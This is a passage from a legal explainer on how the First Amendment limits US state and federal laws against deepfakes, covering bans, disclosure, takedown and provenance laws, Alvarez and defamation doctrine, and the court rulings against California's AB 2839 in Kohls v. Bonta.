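# Constitutional limits on regulating deceptive synthetic media, and what they leave to AI developers

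## Deceptive synthetic media, the laws against it and how courts judge them

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that software, usually generative AI, has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media realistic enough to pass for a genuine record of a real person, such as a recording in which a senator's voice says things the senator never said. Making a deepfake used to take some work. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* cites a 2020 description by the US Government Accountability Office, in which a developer feeds hundreds or thousands of images, usually of faces, into an artificial neural network that learns to identify and reconstruct their patterns. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) write in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that by the 2026 midterm elections the technology was "cheap, convincing, and carried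 in nearly everyone's pocket".

In April 2025, Kuckuk (2025) testified to Vermont legislators for the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) that political campaigns made little use of deepfakes. By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified at least 164 political ads in that election cycle that AI had created or enhanced, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Nearly $80 million was spent on these ads, and about seven in ten carried no AI disclosure. The 164 ads include ordinary production work as well as impersonations, so the count does not show how many deceived anyone.

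State legislatures have passed many laws against deceptive synthetic media, most of them since 2024. Federal judges have blocked several of the election laws under the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects freedom of speech.

### Four example clips

Deepfakes hurt different people in different ways, so a legal rule that looks sensible for one can look absurd for another. Four clips cover most of the range of harms.

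Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr. Reagan", posted clip (a), the Harris parody, to X and YouTube on July 26, 2024. In the video, titled "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", an imitation of Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it the same day in a post that drew over 100 million views, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied that manipulating a voice in such an ad should be illegal. Kohls then sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California recounts these facts in its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

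Clip (b) is the Biden robocall. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there received calls that NOTUS's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren’t Prepared* describes as deepfake robocalls impersonating Joe Biden. The voice told them to save their vote for November, although voting in the primary would not have stopped anyone from voting in the general election.

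Clip (c), the fake confession, is hypothetical. A realistic video shows a candidate admitting to taking a bribe. The candidate never said it, the video carries no label, and it appears online two days before the election.

Clip (d) is a nudified photograph, a realistic naked image of a private person that someone has made with software from an ordinary picture, without that person's consent. Real cases are common, and some happen in schools. According to WHIO, Dorota Mani told members of Congress that her teenage daughter was one of several pupils whose photographs had been turned into deepfake nudes.

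### Five kinds of law

A ban forbids making or spreading certain deepfakes. Maryland's, in force since June 1, 2026, covers images, audio and video that falsely depict a person in a way that looks or sounds genuine, even if they are labeled. According to the Kansas Press Association article, the state must prove that the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly (the scienter requirement), with an aim such as influencing a voting decision, and that there was actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition. The statute does not define "harm". A conviction can bring up to five years in prison. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reports that Maryland's ban applies all year, while Minnesota's and Texas's apply only for a set number of days before an election. Minnesota's requires an intent to injure the candidate or influence the election, according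 to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

Some states ban deepfakes by giving people a property right in their own face and voice. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), cites Virginia, where a candidate could sue over an AI imitation much as a company sues over its trademark. Hawaii passed a law in July 2026 that prohibits deepfakes in ads without the subject's consent.

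A disclosure law allows deceptive synthetic media that carries a prescribed label or disclaimer. This is by far the most common kind of law for elections. California's AB 2355 requires the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." Colorado and Utah require more information, including who made the deepfake, when, and how they edited it. Louisiana's law of June 2026 requires a clear warning on certain campaign ads that falsely depict a candidate. Omitting the warning can bring up to two years in prison if the ad damages a reputation or deceives voters. The law does not require a warning on ads depicting candidates for federal office, including Congress. A sponsor can run a compliant ad for as long as it pays for it, and viewers learn from the warning how the ad was made but not whether its accusation is true.

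Takedown laws require platforms such as X, YouTube or Instagram to remove or label media after someone reports it. The main example is the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025. It requires covered platforms to set up a reporting process and to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report. WashU Law's *Explicit Images* notes that the act leaves state laws on the same subject in force. California's AB 2655 would have required large platforms to block some deceptive election content and label other such content. A judge stopped the state from enforcing it against X and the video site Rumble because it conflicts with Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for content others provide.

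Tool laws, the newest kind, hold the model provider (the company that builds or offers the AI system) responsible for what users make with it. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, expected 2026 bills on non-consensual deepfakes to target generative AI platforms, hosting services and payment processors as well as the people who make the images.

Provenance mandates require a media file to carry a record of its origin. That record can be provenance data, which records how, when and with what tool someone made the media, or a watermark, a hidden signal that a matching detector can find. California's AI Transparency Act, part of which took effect in August 2026, requires disclosures of AI-generated images in general and does not mention elections. Some disclosure laws overlap with provenance mandates. Colorado and Washington require a label in an ad's metadata as well as one that viewers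 see or hear.

Statutes of the same kind can work very differently because states differ on who may enforce them. In most states, the depicted candidate can sue the ad's sponsor. California allowed anyone to sue, while in Maryland only the state can enforce the law.

All five kinds of law also have to define what they cover, which is difficult. Powers Gardner and Cleland, who oppose laws built around a technology, argue that under a narrow definition of AI a deceiver can produce the same lie with another tool, while a broad definition might also cover ordinary photo editing. In AB 2839, the ban that Kohls challenged, California tried to avoid this problem by covering any digitally created or modified content that would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record. That definition keeps deceivers from evading the law by switching tools, but it also covers almost any convincing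 edit.

### How many states have such laws

Thirty-three states had enacted a law on political deepfakes by late July 2026, up from 28 a year earlier, according to Ballotpedia's count in Ryan (2026), *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, updated on October 21, 2026, also lists enacted bills in 33 states. Two of those laws are no longer in effect, because Massachusetts's expired under its own terms in February 2025 and a court struck down Hawaii's.

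NCSL's figures are a little lower. In June 2026 it counted 31 states: 28 required disclosure, and three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) prohibited certain deepfakes even with a label. By August, according to Axios, NCSL counted 29 states with laws in effect and two, California and Hawaii, with laws under permanent injunction. Whether a state has a law in effect depends on which statute is counted, since California enacted a disclosure law, AB 2355, in the same month as the ban it later lost in court. A fair summary is that 33 states have passed an election deepfake law and around 29 have one in force.

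Forty-eight states have laws on sexual deepfakes, and Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) names Ohio and New Mexico as the exceptions. Thirty-six states cover both sexual images of children and intimate images of adults, while the other 12 cover only one of the two.

### Whom the First Amendment binds

The First Amendment begins with the words "Congress shall make no law", and courts apply it to states and cities through the Fourteenth Amendment. It does not bind private companies. Under this rule, called the state action requirement, anyone who complains of censorship under the First Amendment has to point to something the government did. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a private nonprofit that ran public access television channels in New York had suspended two producers. The Supreme Court held that running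 the channels did not make the nonprofit a state actor, so the producers had no First Amendment claim against it.

A company can therefore adopt a rule that a state may not impose. A legislature that forbids every AI imitation of a candidate, including satire, will have to defend the ban in court, but a model provider can put the same ban in its usage policy without facing a First Amendment suit from its users. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* notes that most social media platforms already have their own disclosure rules for political ads. The Constitution even gives platforms some protection here, since the Supreme Court in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) treated a platform's selection of posts for a feed as the platform's own expression.

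But officials cannot use the company's freedom to avoid constitutional limits on the government. A statute that orders a provider to adopt a given policy is state action, and so is a regulator's threat that leaves the provider no real choice.

### The questions a court asks

A judge hearing a challenge to one of these laws asks a fairly fixed series of questions, and an early answer can settle the case.

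Courts first ask whether the law restricts speech at all. A statute against breaking into a voter database regulates conduct, and the First Amendment places few limits on it. Video, audio and images are speech, regardless of the software used to make them. The California judge, John Mendez, compared YouTube videos and posts on X to the newspaper advertisements and political cartoons of an earlier time.

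Courts have long allowed the state to punish a few categories of unprotected speech, among them defamation, fraud, true threats, incitement, obscenity, sexual images of children and speech integral to a crime. A state is in a much stronger position if its law fits within one of these categories, but it still may not take sides within the category, for example by punishing only libels that criticise the government. Falsehood alone is not one of them, which is why much of the argument over deepfakes concerns what a false statement must do, beyond being false, before the state can punish it.

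If the speech is protected, the court classifies the law. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on loudspeakers after ten at night, applies whatever the speaker is saying. A content-based law, such as a rule about depictions of candidates, applies to speech because of its topic or message. A viewpoint-based law burdens only one side of a question. Courts treat viewpoint discrimination as the more serious problem and very rarely uphold laws that involve it.

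Courts then use the classification and the kind of speech to determine the level of scrutiny, meaning how strong the government's justification must be.

| Level | Where courts usually apply it | What the government has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws | A compelling interest, and no less speech-restrictive way of serving it |
| Exacting scrutiny | Rules that make campaigns disclose their funding | An important interest, a substantial relation between it and the rule, and narrow tailoring |
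| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral laws; most limits on commercial advertising | An important or substantial interest, and a reasonably close fit |
| Review of factual commercial disclosures | Required statements of uncontroversial fact in commercial advertising | A reasonable relation to a legitimate aim, without undue burden |

The row a law falls in greatly affects whether it survives. Under strict scrutiny, the court presumes the law unconstitutional and the government must prove otherwise. Under the most lenient test, a law normally survives if it has a sensible reason and imposes only a modest burden. States therefore argue that their label requirements belong near the bottom of the table, while challengers argue that a label on political speech belongs at the top.

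In election cases, the state can usually show a compelling interest. Judges in California and Montana accepted that protecting elections is one, but they ruled against the state on narrow tailoring, the requirement under strict scrutiny that a law restrict no more speech than necessary.

### Facial challenges, as-applied challenges and injunctions

An as-applied challenge claims that a law is invalid when the state uses it against a particular person or particular speech, while a facial challenge claims that the law is invalid in general. Facial challenges are harder to win because most laws have some applications that are clearly constitutional. The Supreme Court has relaxed the standard somewhat in free speech cases. Under *Moody*, a court first works out everything the law covers, then decides which of those applications violate the First Amendment, and strikes the law down if the unconstitutional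 applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. So if the maker of clip (a) brings a facial challenge, the judge must also consider clip (c).

Lawsuits take years and may not end before an election, so challengers usually ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops enforcement while the case is undecided. They must show that they are likely to succeed on the merits, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that an injunction serves the public interest. In speech cases, the decision depends almost entirely on likely success. When a federal court in Montana considered that state's deepfake law in September 2026, it found that the remaining factors favour the plaintiff once there is a serious First Amendment question, according to the summary in AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government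 v. Knudsen*.

A court that grants a preliminary injunction is predicting the outcome of the case, and the final judgment can differ. In *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*, Mendez (2025) again ruled against California's ban, without a trial, and the state has appealed.

The federal injunction against Montana's AI campaign ad law protects only the plaintiffs, a political committee and its treasurer. In limiting its order to them, the court cited *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court's 2025 decision against injunctions that reach beyond the parties to a case. Montana may still enforce the law against everyone else, although one could infer from the headline of Lutey (2026), *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, that the law is blocked entirely.

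## When false statements are protected and when they are not

*United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a spoken lie, is the leading authority for the rule that falsehood alone does not remove First Amendment protection. The California judge who blocked AB 2839 drew on it. But no opinion in *Alvarez* won a majority, so lawyers still dispute how far the rule goes.

### The lie about the medal

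In 2007 Xavier Alvarez attended his first meeting as a board member of a water district in Claremont, California. He introduced himself as a retired marine who had received the Congressional Medal of Honor, the highest American award for valor. None of this was true. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration, punishable by up to six months in prison, or a year if the lie concerned the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the lie had hurt anyone or gained the liar anything, and Alvarez seems to have wanted only respect. He pleaded guilty but kept his right to challenge the Act, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3.

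Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for a plurality of four. The government argued that false statements have no value and therefore no protection, and some earlier opinions contained language to that effect. Kennedy replied that this language came from cases about defamation, fraud or some other legal harm caused by a falsehood. The government also pointed to the laws against perjury, lying to federal officials and impersonating them. Kennedy accepted those laws because they protect something besides truth, such as the integrity of a court's judgment. If falsity alone were enough to remove protection, he saw no limit on the subjects about which a legislature could make lying a crime.

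He then applied strict scrutiny. The government had a compelling interest in the honor of the medal, but it had not shown that false claims lowered the public's regard for it, or that counter-speech (answering a lie instead of restricting it) would fail. Alvarez's case suggested that counter-speech worked. People thought he was a phony before the FBI began to investigate. After the press reported the lie, a fellow board member called on him to resign.

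Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed that the Act was invalid but used a more lenient test, which he called intermediate scrutiny. He asked whether the law's harm to speech was out of proportion to its benefits. He thought this test suitable because the Act dealt with "easily verifiable facts" and not with subjects such as religion or history. He still saw dangers in the Act. A lie can do good, for example by stopping a panic. An honest speaker with a poor memory might keep quiet for fear of prosecution, and a prosecutor might go after only the liars whose politics the government disliked.

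Breyer also listed laws that already punish lies and showed that nearly all of them are limited in some way to lies likely to cause harm.

| Kind of lie | What usually limits the law |
|---|---|
| Fraud | The lie was material, the victim relied on it, and the victim suffered an actual injury |
| Defamation | The statement is of a kind that harms a person's reputation |
| False light and intentional infliction of emotional distress | The lie tends to hurt a specific person's feelings, dignity or privacy |
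| Perjury | The speaker was under oath and the lie was material |
| Lying to government officials | The lie was material and likely to interfere with a department's work |
| False reports of attacks or disasters | Substantial public harm was foreseeable or very likely |
| Impersonating an official | The impostor acted the part, and may have to have deceived someone into doing something |
| Trademark infringement | Buyers are likely to be confused |

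The Stolen Valor Act contained no such limit and applied even to boasting in a bar. Breyer suggested that Congress could write a narrower law, perhaps one that required specific harm. Congress did so in 2013. The new Act covers people who lie about their military service to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit, according to Hudson's *United States v. Alvarez*, an entry in the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

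Justice Samuel Alito dissented, with Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas. He argued that false statements of fact deserve no protection for their own sake, and that courts should protect them only where punishing them would deter people from saying true things. He thought the Act posed no such risk because it covered only knowing lies about verifiable facts within the speaker's own knowledge and did not cover satire. He also doubted that counter-speech would be enough, because the Defense Department had said it could build at most a database of certain top honors awarded since 2001.

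### What the split leaves open

Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), when no opinion has five votes, lower courts normally follow the justices who joined the result on the narrowest grounds. Officials who defend laws that ban lies argue that in *Alvarez* those justices were Breyer and Kagan, so intermediate scrutiny applies. The Anoka County Attorney (2023) took this position when he defended a Minnesota ban on lies about voting. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, Stras (2026) rejected it for the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota and six other states. He held that neither opinion supporting the result in *Alvarez* is a logical subset of the other, so neither binds lower courts by itself, and that laws against false political speech face strict scrutiny anyway.

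The votes look more favorable to the states when counted by issue. Six justices agreed that falsity alone does not remove protection. But five (Breyer, Kagan and the three dissenters) would have given the government more room than strict scrutiny allows when a lie concerns an easily checked fact. The law professor Eugene Volokh concludes that the justices, taken together, appeared to apply intermediate scrutiny to the lie about the medal (Volokh (2022), *When Are Lies Constitutionally Protected?*). Those five justices also wanted strong protection for statements about history, religion, the social sciences and similar subjects, where they thought it dangerous to let the state judge what is true. A deepfake of a candidate shares features with both kinds of statement. Anyone with the right records can check whether the candidate spoke the words, but the subject is politics, where Breyer considered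 prosecution "particularly dangerous" because it might change the result of an election.

Volokh explains the pattern of the cases by comparing how well different institutions can correct lies. Historians, journalists and political opponents have the means and the motive to correct lies about history or the government, so courts leave the job to them. Few people will look into a lie about a private individual, so courts offer a trial instead. On this account, it may matter who appears in a deepfake, because hundreds of reporters will check a suspicious video of a presidential candidate, but nobody may check one of a school board candidate.

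### Lies the law can punish

Defamation is the most obvious unprotected category for a deepfake law to use. It is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, made to someone else, that damages the person's reputation. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court required public officials to also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Lawyers call this standard actual malice, although it does not require ill will. The Court later extended it to other public figures. *Sullivan* arose from a newspaper advertisement with several errors, including a claim that police had arrested Martin Luther King Jr. seven times, when they had arrested him four times. The Court wanted to leave room for honest mistakes about people in power. It also held that nobody can be liable for libeling the government, even with a deliberate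 lie.

Actual malice is usually hard to prove, but it should be easier to prove against the maker of a deepfake. A person who generates a recording of a confession knows the confession never happened. People who share the recording may believe it, in which case the candidate has no claim against them. Defamation also requires a damaging statement that viewers would take as fact. A fake in which a candidate praises a rival's tax plan might lose the candidate votes without defaming anyone. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to let a public figure recover damages for a parody that nobody could reasonably have understood as fact.

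Fraud requires a material lie, a victim who relies on it, and an injury. Kennedy's opinion in *Alvarez* extends the idea to false claims that secure money or "other valuable considerations", such as a job offer. A scammer who clones a relative's voice to obtain a bank transfer commits ordinary fraud. Political deepfakes fit less well because they usually obtain votes rather than money. Volokh points out that a lying candidate seeks a paid job, which makes the lie somewhat resemble financial fraud, but he still leans against prosecuting campaign lies.

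Impersonating a federal official is a federal crime, even if the victim loses no money. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Lepowitch* (1943) that it is enough that the impostor tries to make someone act in a way they otherwise would not have. The statute covers only people who pose as officers or employees of the United States, so it does not protect a challenger who holds no office. Some lower courts have gone further and allowed laws against lying about who wrote or endorsed campaign material. In one Illinois case, a judge stopped Democratic candidates from urging people to "Vote REP", supposedly short for the Representation for Every Person Party. Volokh, who collects these cases, asks whether *Alvarez* has weakened them.

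States also once seemed free to punish lies about when, where or how to vote. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), a case about political clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court said in a footnote that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. Volokh thinks such lies are easier to regulate than other campaign lies because they are narrow, easy to check, and often told too late for anyone to correct. He cites the election law scholar Richard Hasen for the view that states may punish them.

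Minnesota passed a law of this kind in 2023. It applies within 60 days of an election to anyone who knowingly transmits materially false information with the intent to prevent another person from voting. The Minnesota Voters Alliance sued because it wanted to keep saying that felons still under supervision may not vote. A state statute lets them vote once they leave prison, but the group believes the statute violates the state constitution. The district judge sided with the state, as Democracy Docket's *Minnesota Law Prohibiting Election Disinformation and Voter Intimidation Upheld by Federal Judge* describes. In August 2026 the Eighth Circuit reversed the denial of a preliminary injunction.

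Stras read the *Mansky* footnote to mean that a state may ban such messages when the ban is otherwise constitutional. He found no historic category of unprotected speech for lies about voting, and held that the law did not qualify as a fraud law because it did not require any listener to rely on the lie. The law then failed strict scrutiny because Minnesota has contact details for every felon under supervision and could tell them their rights. It was also lopsided, since it would have allowed the group to advertise that 16-year-olds can vote.

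The ruling is preliminary and concerns a disputed reading of a constitution, on which the group may be right. Another court could reasonably treat a leaflet with the wrong election date differently, because the correct date is not in dispute. But Stras's points about reliance and historical tradition would also apply to the leaflet, so states in the Eighth Circuit can no longer assume that a law against lies about voting procedures would survive a constitutional challenge.

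### Campaign lies before deepfakes

Many states had laws against lying in campaigns long before generative AI. Volokh found a few decisions that upheld such laws, all from before *Alvarez*. Three federal appeals courts have since ruled against laws of this kind.

Minnesota's law made it a gross misdemeanor to help prepare or distribute paid political advertising about a ballot question while knowing it was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Groups that campaigned against school-funding measures challenged the law. Writing for the Eighth Circuit in *281 Care Committee, et al v. Ross Arneson, et al*, Beam (2014) applied strict scrutiny and struck it down. The county attorneys defending it had relied on common sense instead of evidence that lies were distorting votes. Beam thought the law itself could distort votes, because anyone could file a complaint and tie up an opponent just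 before an election. One citizens' group had complained about seventeen statements in material opposing a $25.6 million school bond. A judge dismissed fourteen of the complaints at the outset, and a panel dismissed the other three after about a month of proceedings.

Ohio's law prohibited knowingly or recklessly false statements about a candidate in campaign materials, if the speaker designed them to help elect or defeat that candidate. Violators faced prison or a fine, according to Justia's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016). Steven Driehaus, a congressman who had voted for the Affordable Care Act, filed a complaint in 2010 against the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group that accused him of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. The group sued. In 2014 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the group could challenge the law without waiting for a prosecution, and sent the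 case back. The Sixth Circuit then applied *Alvarez* and struck the law down, as National Law Review's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down Ohio Political False-Statements Laws* (2016) reports. Driehaus's defamation claim against the group also failed, according to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Ends Driehaus's Defamation Case*.

Ohio's own attorney general had given the Supreme Court figures, which Beam reports, on how the law worked in practice from 2001 to 2010. The state's elections commission found violations in 90 cases, dismissed 48 after a hearing and 260 for lack of probable cause, and dropped 112 more because the complainant withdrew or stopped pursuing the case. Fewer than one in five of these complaints succeeded, but every one gave a speaker something to answer during a campaign.

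A North Carolina law about 90 years old made it a crime to spread a "derogatory report" about a candidate while knowing it to be false or recklessly disregarding its truth or falsity. During the 2020 race for attorney general, Juliette Grimmett, a survivor of sexual assault, said in an ad that the candidate Jim O'Neill had left 1,500 rape kits on a shelf. A committee that supported O'Neill filed a complaint. In *Grimmett v. Freeman* (2023), the Fourth Circuit found the law probably unconstitutional for two reasons. The wording appeared to cover some true statements, since a person can be reckless about a claim that turns out to be accurate. The law also protected only candidates, so under it, the court wrote, people "may lie with impunity about businesspeople, celebrities, purely private citizens" (quoted in ABA Journal).

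That second reason creates a problem for election deepfake laws, many of which also single out candidates. The *Grimmett* court treated singling out candidates as content discrimination even while assuming that the law covered only false statements.

### Whether a deepfake is more than a lie

A state can accept all of these rulings and still argue that they do not settle whether it can restrict deepfakes. It can argue that a deepfake is forged evidence rather than an assertion, that viewers cannot discount it as they would a claim, and that it appropriates a real person's identity. These premises are not equally strong, so each needs to be examined separately.

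The idea of forged evidence captures a difference between making a false claim and faking a recording. Viewers of an ad that accuses a candidate of taking a bribe have to trust the advertiser, but viewers of a fake video of the candidate confessing seem to see it for themselves. The idea also avoids a problem in the campaign cases, where judges struggled to separate facts from opinions, because whether a recording is genuine is normally a question of fact. Volokh makes the related point that listeners are especially inclined to believe people who lie about what they have personally witnessed, and that others find such lies especially hard to rebut.

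But Volokh would punish such lies only when they also amount to fraud, perjury or some other kind of lie that the law generally punishes. *Alvarez* supports this view. Kennedy wrote that perjury is unprotected because it threatens the integrity of judgments, not simply because it is false. A forged video poses that threat when it is submitted to a court, but not when it is posted on YouTube. Forgery laws do not cover all such videos, because they generally require an intent to defraud. For forged evidence in public debate to become a new category of unprotected speech, the government would have to show a long tradition of punishing it, and it is not obvious that such a tradition exists.

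A state defending a deepfake law under strict scrutiny would have to prove that viewers cannot discount deepfakes. Kennedy and Beam refused to accept common sense as proof that lies do harm. Written forgeries can persuade people too. In October 1880 a New York newspaper printed a forged letter in which James Garfield, the Republican candidate for president, appeared to favor Chinese immigration, then a very unpopular position. Garfield had to deny it days before the election, which he won narrowly. Viewers may learn to distrust recordings as they see more fakes, but constant stories about exposed deepfakes could also make them doubt genuine recordings. Alito warned of a similar effect in *Alvarez*, writing that constant stories about exposed impostors would make people skeptical of military awards in general.

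The point about identity seems the most promising for the states, because it connects deepfakes to laws that courts already accept. A cloned voice misleads listeners about who is speaking, much as a false endorsement does, and it has an identifiable victim. Breyer thought trademark law was perhaps the closest analogy to the Stolen Valor Act, and trademark law typically requires proof of likely confusion. But a comedian who mocks a politician has to sound like the politician, so a law against all imitation would forbid parody as well as fraud. Requiring that a reasonable viewer would take the recording as genuine helps, but it may not be enough, since a judge blocked AB 2839 even though it had such a requirement.

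On balance, the argument supports a narrow law more than a new category of unprotected speech. Such a law might require that the maker knew the recording was fake, that reasonable viewers would believe it, and that it caused a specific harm to the person shown or to someone who relied on it. This is close to what Breyer recommended. It might still fail in the Eighth Circuit, where any law against false political speech must pass strict scrutiny unless it stays within a historic category. Volokh thinks courts might accept a law against false statements in roughly the last three days of a campaign, when there is little time to reply, although he would prefer to leave even those to opponents and the press. He names the law professor William Marshall as a prominent defender of broader laws.

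### The clips

Clip (a), the Harris parody, falls into none of the categories. Its title identifies it as a parody, and a viewer is unlikely to believe that Harris would describe herself as "the ultimate diversity hire" in her own advertisement. A copy without the title would be a somewhat closer case, but most people would still recognize the joke from the script. The clip is not fraud, since nobody gave up anything of value because of it, and it gives no false information about voting.

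The Biden robocall, clip (b), is harder to classify. A defamation claim would be weak, because advising people to save their vote is not disgraceful. The call resembles impersonation of an official, since Biden was president, but the voice gave political advice and did not claim to exercise any power of the office. The best argument for punishing the call is that it faked its source and also falsely suggested that voting in the primary would use up a vote in November. If a prosecutor could find a voter who stayed home because of the call, that would supply the reliance that Stras found missing from Minnesota's law. His decision does not bind courts in New Hampshire in any event.

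Clip (c), the fake confession, is the clearest case. It falsely shows the candidate admitting to a crime and presents the admission as fact, and its maker knows the confession never took place. Those are the elements of defamation with actual malice, so the First Amendment would not prevent the candidate from recovering damages, though probably long after the election. A criminal ban is less certain to be constitutional. *Grimmett* suggests that a state law against knowingly faked, defamatory recordings of anyone would be safer than one that protects only candidates.

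## Why courts find that election deepfake laws discriminate by viewpoint

A state that wants to punish lies has to show what harm they do. In *Alvarez*, Justice Breyer practically invited legislatures to limit their laws to harmful falsehoods, and California and Montana both limited their election deepfake laws this way. Two federal judges then held that these laws discriminated by viewpoint, because they punished deepfakes that damaged a candidate but not those that flattered one. The problem is clearest in the text of California's AB 2839.

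### What AB 2839 prohibited

Governor Newsom signed AB 2839 on September 17, 2024, and it took effect immediately. According to the California Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025), the state's main brief defending the law, a plaintiff had to prove that the defendant knowingly distributed an advertisement or other "election communication" with malice, in the *Sullivan* sense of knowing or reckless falsehood. An election communication was any public communication about a candidate, a ballot measure, voting or the counting of votes, so an ordinary post on X could qualify.

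The communication also had to contain "materially deceptive" content, meaning an intentional digital fake that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. Minor edits, such as brightening a picture or removing background noise, did not count. The content had to depict one of four subjects and be "reasonably likely" to have a particular bad effect.

| Subject | What the media falsified | Likely effect |
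|---|---|---|
| A candidate | Something the candidate did or said | Harm to a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects |
| An elections official | Something the official did or said in connection with a California election | Falsely undermining confidence in the outcome |
| An elected official | Something the official did or said in connection with a California election | Falsely undermining confidence in the outcome |
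| A voting machine, ballot, voting site or other election property | Its condition or use, in a material way | Falsely undermining confidence in the outcome |

The ban applied for 120 days before any election in California. For elections officials and equipment, it continued for 60 days afterward.

Candidates, campaign committees and elections officials could sue, as could any "recipient", which included anyone who had seen or heard the media. A plaintiff could seek an order against further distribution, as well as damages and legal fees, even from someone who had only reposted the media. The plaintiff had to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard for a civil case.

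The main exemptions let candidates publish fake media of themselves, news organizations show deepfakes in their coverage, and satirists publish their work, but only with the prescribed label. Broadcasters and websites were also exempt from damages. According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the bill once exempted satire and parody outright, but legislators replaced that exemption with the labeling rule in coordination with Newsom's office.

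Clip (c), the fake confession, fits this law exactly, and the legislature's findings mention a false image of a candidate accepting a bribe. Clip (b), the Biden robocall, fits less well, although legislators cited it as a reason for the law. A call that tells supporters to stay home might hurt Biden's electoral prospects, but the provisions on officials and equipment cover only content that could undermine confidence in the outcome. Another of the legislature's examples was a robocall in the governor's voice that sends voters to the wrong polling place, and it is not clear that such a call would undermine that confidence. Clip (d), the nudified photograph of a private person, falls outside the law because its subject is not in the table.

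### From content to viewpoint

Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed AB 2839, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California granted a preliminary injunction on October 2, 2024. In that first order, Judge Mendez held that the law was content-based because it applied to speech about candidates and elections and because it separated acceptable from unacceptable speech by whether it was true. He did not mention viewpoint. His main concern was the law's breadth. He called most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and thought, for example, that the confidence provisions might cover AI-generated estimates of voter turnout.

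Two more plaintiffs joined before the final judgment: The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a Californian who blogs about politics. In the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, August 29, 2025), Mendez added the more serious finding that the law discriminated by viewpoint. The law punished a fake that was likely to harm a candidate's prospects or undermine confidence in an election, but not one that helped the candidate or strengthened confidence. Suppose one person posts clip (c) and another posts an equally convincing fake of the same candidate pulling a child from a flooded car. Both have invented an event to influence voters, but only the first person would be liable.

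Mendez relied on *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal rule against registering "immoral or scandalous" trademarks. The rule favored messages that agreed with conventional morality over messages that offended it. A law can discriminate by viewpoint in this way without favoring a political party. Liberty Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group that later supported the plaintiffs on appeal, also cites *Matal v. Tam* (2017), in which Justice Alito wrote that a federal ban on disparaging trademarks was viewpoint-based even though it protected Democrats and Republicans alike. By the same reasoning, AB 2839 favored praise of candidates over criticism of them.

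Mendez also found that the law discriminated among speakers. Candidates who faked footage of themselves could publish it with a label, as could broadcasters, but he described other speakers, including the plaintiffs, as categorically barred. Courts distrust such distinctions because a legislature can suppress a message by restricting the people likely to express it. The distinction was less sharp for Kohls than Mendez suggested, since satirists could also publish with a label. It mattered more for people who wanted to use an altered image to make a serious point, because they could not publish it even with a label.

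The viewpoint finding mattered most in the facial challenge. California argued that *Moody* required the court to weigh the law's valid applications against its invalid ones, and it listed several it considered valid, including defamatory fakes, fake robocalls about voting and deepfakes from foreign actors. Mendez agreed that the law had some valid applications. But he read *Iancu* to mean that they cannot save a law that discriminates by viewpoint on its face, because the discrimination is present every time the state applies the law. On this view, it did not help California that a better law could punish clip (c).

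He added that the invalid applications would outweigh the valid ones anyway, but he did not compare them in detail. A court that rejected the viewpoint finding would have to make that comparison, and the result is less certain than he implied.

### Beyond defamation and fraud

California also argued that AB 2839 mostly covered lies that states may already punish. The law's malice requirement came from defamation law. For lies that damage no one's reputation, the state relied on *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (2018), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld parts of an Idaho law against lying to obtain records or a job at an agricultural facility. The court reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect lies told for material gain or lies that cause a legally recognized harm. California said a candidate who spreads a deepfake of an opponent also makes a material gain, in votes and a better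 chance of winning office.

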